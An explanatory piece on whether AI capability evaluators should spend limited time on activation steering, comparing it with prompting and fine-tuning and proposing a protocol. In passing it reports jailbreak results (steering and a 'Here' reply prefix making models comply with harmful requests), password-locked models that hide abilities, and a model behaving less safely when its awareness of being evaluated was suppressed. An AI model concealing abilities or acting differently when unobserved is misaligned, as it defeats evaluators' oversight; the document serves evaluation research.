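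## Whether capability evaluators should spend effort on steering

Capability evaluators try to find out how well a model can do with help, which they call elicitation, and they usually have only days or weeks for it. An evaluator who has the model's weights could spend some of that time on steering. On most benchmarks, prompts, worked examples and extra samples will raise scores more for the same time. So will fine-tuning, if the score should reflect what people who hold the weights could achieve. Steering is worth a short trial in a few cases, mainly when something stops the model from writing out its reasoning or when labelled examples are too scarce for fine-tuning.

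This advice applies to ordinary models. Models trained to conceal an ability, like those in *The Elicitation Game* that show it only when given a password, need to be considered separately.

### What each method costs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as output token probabilities, and lets the evaluator fine-tune on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator change activations, which steering requires, so steering needs deeper access than fine-tuning.

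The table compares seven methods for an evaluator who uses 300 labelled questions to choose between settings. The amounts of labelled data come mostly from published experiments. The answer counts are rough calculations that assume 20 settings are tried, with one answer being one response to one question.

| Method | Labelled data beyond the 300 questions | Access | Computation before the final test | Settings to search |
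|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | None | Black-box | 6,000 answers | Wording, answer format |
| Worked examples | About 3 to 8 solved questions | Black-box | 6,000 answers, with longer prompts | Number, choice and order of examples |
| Chain of thought | None | Black-box | 300 longer answers per wording | Wording, token limit |
| More samples | None for a majority vote | Black-box | 300 answers per extra sample | Number of samples, randomness, voting rule |
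| Fine-tuning | Hundreds to thousands of solved questions | Grey-box | 20 training runs and 6,000 answers | Learning rate, length of training, size of the update |
| Extracted vector | 50 pairs of solutions to 1,600 graded answers | White-box | One pass through the model per text, then 6,000 answers | Layer, strength, token positions, sometimes heads or features |
| Trained vector | Thousands of questions with checkable answers | White-box | About 500,000 answers for one pass through GSM8K | Layers, learning rate, answers per question |

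Extracting a vector takes little compute, since 50 pairs of solutions need only 100 passes through the model. Nearly all the compute goes to the search over settings. Steering also needs code that changes the model's activations as it runs. If that code adds the vector at the wrong position, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that steering doesn't work.

### Where steering has an advantage

Steering is most likely to beat fine-tuning when labelled data are scarce. With about 40 questions, inference-time intervention beat fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, although a few-shot prompt beat both. An evaluator can also use a steering vector together with a good prompt, which clearly helped two of the six models in He and colleagues' GSM8K experiments.

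A steering vector adds almost no computation per token and can make answers shorter. On GSM8K, steered direct answers from Llama-3.1-8B were on average 151 tokens shorter than its chains of thought. But if a search over 20 settings produces 6,000 answers of 83 tokens each, it uses about 498,000 tokens, and the evaluator has to run about 3,300 questions to save that many. With 256 settings, the evaluator has to run about 42,000. Few evaluators will run that many questions, and the steered answers were also less accurate than chain of thought.

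The largest gains come when the prompt suppresses chain of thought, which matters if the evaluator wants to know how a model performs in a product that requires brief answers. However, the steered models often gained by writing out some reasoning anyway, and a vector that works this way can't help if the product allows only a single token.

A vector can also lead evaluators to a better prompt. Sinii and colleagues, for example, traced most of one vector's gain to the opening word "To". After a finding like this, an evaluator can use the word without the vector.

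### Why the time usually goes further elsewhere

Steering gains less when the baseline is a strong prompt, and a vector that helps one model may do nothing for another, so an evaluator can't know in advance that searching for one will be worthwhile. The search also takes time from methods with a better record. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the UK government, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have. The techniques it lists include better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. The steering papers don't express their gains in training compute, so the two can't be compared directly, but most of their gains over a good prompt are a few points.

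Even well-funded evaluators have little time. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems' capabilities and autonomy, designed an example protocol for a small team with about a month and a budget of a few million dollars. Outside evaluators often get much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They also say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or adapt existing ones. A steering search would rarely fit such a schedule, even if the developer granted white-box access.

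White-box access has uses besides steering, such as reading token probabilities, which let an evaluator estimate performance more precisely from fewer samples, as Charnock and colleagues point out. This makes every score the evaluator reports more precise, while a steering vector improves one score at best.

### Steered states that no prompt can produce

A steered score also may not describe what most users can get from a model, because they can only type prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt gives a model exactly the activations that steering produces.

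A model has a finite vocabulary and reads prompts of limited length, so it can receive only a finite, though enormous, number of prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. The possible activations are therefore a finite set of points in a continuous space, and almost all of that space lies between them. If the points were 0.31, 0.74 and 1.20 on a line, adding 0.5 to the first would give 0.81, which no prompt produces.

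To turn this into a proof, Mishra and colleagues have to rule out a coincidence in which the shifted point lands on another prompt's point. They define

g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

Here Θ is the model's weights, r is the activation before steering, v is the steering vector, and r′ is the activation from some other prompt. A coincidence means that g = 0. For common designs, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which g isn't zero. The argument also covers difference-of-means vectors, which depend on the weights, and carries over from randomly initialized models to trained ones. Someone could choose a vector to force a match at one token, but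 the activations would then differ at the next.

They also searched for prompts that would reproduce recorded activations in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matched. The search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. In another test, they put up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to comply, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

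That last result limits what the theorem means for evaluators. The theorem concerns exact equality of activations, so it would apply even to a vector too small to change any answer. A prompt that produces different activations can still produce the same answers. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether prompts can come close to steered activations. Their theory also doesn't cover rounding in the model's arithmetic, although a test with heavily rounded weights gave the same result.

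Both outcomes occurred in their test of refusals. They started a model's replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here" and counted how often it complied. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 4% of the requests normally, 93% with "Here" and 99% with steering. A version trained against attacks on its activations complied with none normally or with "Here", but with 91% under steering. Other prompts might have worked on that version, but someone who measured only the steered rate would have greatly overestimated how often starting the reply with "Here" works on it.

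A steered score therefore can't be used to estimate what a user with prompt access would get. It may be too high, as in the refusal test, or too low, because a good prompt often beats steering. It is more relevant to people who can change the model, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one. But they can also fine-tune it, so an evaluator learns something extra about them from a steered score only if steering beats fine-tuning or fine-tuning would cost them too much.

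### What the published guidance covers

Published advice on elicitation contains very little about steering. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published the best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its elicitation section covers prompts, sampling settings, reasoning effort and repeated trials, but not steering or fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's public summary of its protocol doesn't mention steering either. In its guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators to improve a model with fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a long task), but doesn't mention steering.

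European rules come closest to requiring evaluators to try steering. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarizes the relevant part of the code of practice, which requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". The examples are test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. They don't include steering, but the requirement would cover it if it became part of the state of the art.

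Charnock and colleagues go further than the official guidance, arguing that interventions on a model's activations can uncover dangerous capabilities that evaluators would miss with prompts alone. They use this as a reason to give evaluators white-box access, but they don't recommend a steered score for any benchmark.

Developers describe their own elicitation in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's summary records that Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and five attempts per question in some tests on weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic has also used steering, but to test how the model tends to behave rather than how many questions it can answer. According to Mishra and colleagues, Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but gave more when researchers used steering to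 suppress its awareness of being evaluated, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. These examples don't show whether developers have tried steering to raise capability scores, and a developer might not report a method that didn't help.

### An order of steps for one benchmark

The International Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator with a 1,000-question benchmark could therefore use 5, 700 and 295 questions, which would give the final score a standard error of up to 2.9 points. Moving 200 questions from tuning to the final set would cut that maximum to 2.2 points.

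1. Decide whether the score should describe users who can only write prompts or people who hold the weights.
2. Run the 5 exploratory questions, read every answer, and fix faults that have nothing to do with ability, such as cut-off answers, wrong formats and refusals.
3. Compare about 20 prompts on 300 of the tuning questions. Include chain of thought, worked examples and a few opening words.
4. Take several samples per question with the best prompt and try a majority vote. Report the number of samples with the score.
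5. If the score should cover people who hold the weights, fine-tune on the other 400 tuning questions and choose the training settings on the 300.
6. Try steering only if the model can't write out its reasoning, if fine-tuning failed for lack of data, or if a day or two remains. Build one difference-of-means vector from the 400 questions and add it to the best prompt at four layers and three strengths. Put a random vector through the same 12 settings. The two searches take 7,200 answers, slightly more than the 20 prompts did.
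7. If the real vector helps, check which words it promotes, especially at the start of the answer, and test them in the prompt.
8. Run the best version of each method once on the final questions, and report prompted, fine-tuned and steered scores separately, with the access each one needs.

The steering trial in step 6 should end after one round unless the real vector clearly beats the random one. The evaluator can compare the best run of each on the 300 questions. Suppose the model answers 30 questions correctly only with the real vector and 12 only with the random one. The difference is 18 questions, or 6 points, and its standard error is √42/300, about 2.2 points. The difference is more than two standard errors, so another round is reasonable. If the counts were 20 and 12, the difference would be 2.7 points with a standard error of 1.9, and the evaluator should stop.

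METR's protocol judges the whole process by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Under its guidelines, evaluators can stop work on the tuning questions once they have fixed the failures unrelated to ability and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, addressing the five most important is enough. An untested steering vector isn't a reason to continue, because nobody can yet predict that it will help.
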